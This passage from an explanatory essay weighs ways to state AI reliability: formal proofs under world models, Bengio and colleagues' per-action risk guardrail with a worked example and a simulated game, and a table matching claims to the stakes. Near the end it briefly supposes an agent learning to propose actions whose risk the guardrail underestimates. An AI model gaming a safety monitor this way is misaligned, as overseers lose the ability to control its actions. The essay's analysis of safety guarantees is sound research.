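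Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the world. For the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in part of the computer system, but no proof covered the parachute or the wind. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already explained that researchers could prove the correctness of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, because traditional software runs on a fixed machine that its designers know. An AI system, by contrast, works in an environment that its designers know only in part.

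For some dangers, nobody is close to having an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. That is feasible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, since the machine can compare each order with the list. Proving that a new sequence is harmless to people would require a model of human biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

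Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the world model's error per step, ε, is one in 1,000, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. A 99.9% guarantee requires an ε of about one in a million. By the rule of three, somebody would have to compare the model with reality for three million steps without finding an error to show that ε is that small. Using the proof therefore means testing the world model instead of the system, which is just as demanding.

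Replacing a probability with a proof based on a model of the world is most attractive when the world changes more slowly than the system. Once engineers have established a model of how cars brake on wet roads, they can use it for every new version of the driving software, while a record of safe miles applies mainly to the version that drove them. Proofs are poorly suited to fraud detection, because thieves may change their methods faster than a bank can confirm a model of those methods.

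Anyone relying on a proof also needs a plan for when its assumptions fail. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a driverless car monitors whether conditions still match its world model. If they don't, it switches to a backup system that has to meet fewer safety rules under weaker assumptions. The bank's excluded conditions serve the same purpose if someone checks for them while the filter is running.

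Some limits may remain even with better models. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier that never certifies a false claim is limited by the amount of information in each case it examines, however much computing power it has. This matters less if developers can choose a system simple enough to verify. For example, checking the bank's £10,000 rule doesn't require a verifier that can analyse the whole filter.

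### A limit on the risk of each action

Tests before launch give one reliability figure for all later use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes such tests as spot checks and proposes estimating the risk of each action just before the system takes it. If the risk is too high, a guardrail blocks the action. For the bank, this would limit the risk on each payment, whereas adaptive conformal inference controls only the average over many payments.

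Nobody knows the true risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is correct. If the committee always believed its most pessimistic member, it would never underestimate the risk, but it would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk estimate from any theory that remains credible given the data.

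Suppose there are three theories about what will happen if an AI assistant carries out a certain transfer.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.77%. The cautious method goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With α = 5%, it drops theory C, because 1% is less than 5% of the total, so the limit is 2%, the highest risk among the remaining theories. With α = 0.5%, it keeps theory C, and the limit is 50%.

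A smaller α gives more confidence. Let q be the true theory's probability before any data came in. If α is smaller than δ × q, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit is never below the true risk of any action. If q is 10%, α = 0.5% gives almost 95% confidence, but α = 5% gives less than 50%. The proof uses the same kind of reasoning about fair bets as the sequential tests. Data from the true theory can make that theory look less likely for a while, but seldom by a large factor.

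The result is useful here mainly because it holds even if the distribution keeps changing. However, the candidates must include the true theory from the start, and that theory must already describe how the world will change. For fraud, one of the candidates would have to include the thieves' next method. If that theory started with a probability of one in a million, 95% confidence would require an α below one in 20 million, so theories with almost no support could block a payment.

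Bengio and colleagues tried their method in a simulated game. An agent chooses one of ten actions each turn, for up to 25 turns, and earns a reward each time. The game explodes if a reward exceeds a certain level, so the actions with the highest rewards tend to be the most dangerous. There are only 1,024 candidate descriptions of how rewards work, so a computer can calculate each one's probability exactly.

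With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At high values of α, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simple average over the theories. The game therefore gives little reason to expect the guardrail to outperform averaging, though the simple average has no comparable guarantee.

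A limit on the risk of each action must be paired with a limit on the number of actions. A 10% risk of an explosion may sound tolerable once, but an agent that takes 25 such independent risks has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

For real systems, nobody can list and weigh all the theories exactly, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the calculation. Bengio hopes that more computing power will bring the approximation closer to the exact answer, so that safety improves as AI gets more powerful. But the network can make mistakes, and the agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Somebody would then have to measure how often the guardrail fails, which means relying on a probability again.

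### Matching the claim to the job

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a single failure can do, how quickly the demands or their correct answers change, and how soon anyone learns those answers. Whether change is too fast depends on how long the claim takes to check. A claim of 99.999% reliability takes longer to check than a claim of 99.9%, so the same payments can change too fast for the first claim but not the second.

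A single system may need several claims. The bank can state a probability for ordinary card payments, prove that large transfers always go to a clerk, and limit how many times anyone can try the same card. An AI agent that answers questions and issues refunds should have separate figures for wrong answers and wrong refunds. The separate measures of consistency and robustness that the Princeton researchers used would also be more informative than a single combined score.

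The table gives a starting point. Where a job fits more than one row, the row with the greater harm should decide.

| Harm from one failure | Speed of change | Correct answers | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Slow | Plentiful | A probability with a confidence bound, a monitoring rule and an expiry date |
| Small | Fast | Prompt | A long-run error rate from an adaptive method, with the average size of its prediction sets |
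| Small | Fast | Late or scarce | A dated test result, with no promise about current performance |
| Serious but limited | Slow | Plentiful | A separate probability for each serious type of failure, with use expanding in stages |
| Serious but limited | Fast | Late or scarce | A cautious risk limit for each action, with people deciding the doubtful cases |
| Serious, with opponents choosing the demands | Fast | Any | A proven rule for every demand, plus a limit on the number of attempts |
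| Catastrophic or irreversible | Any | None for the event itself | A proof of narrow properties under stated assumptions, with expert judgement of the remaining risk; no deployment if that risk is unacceptable |
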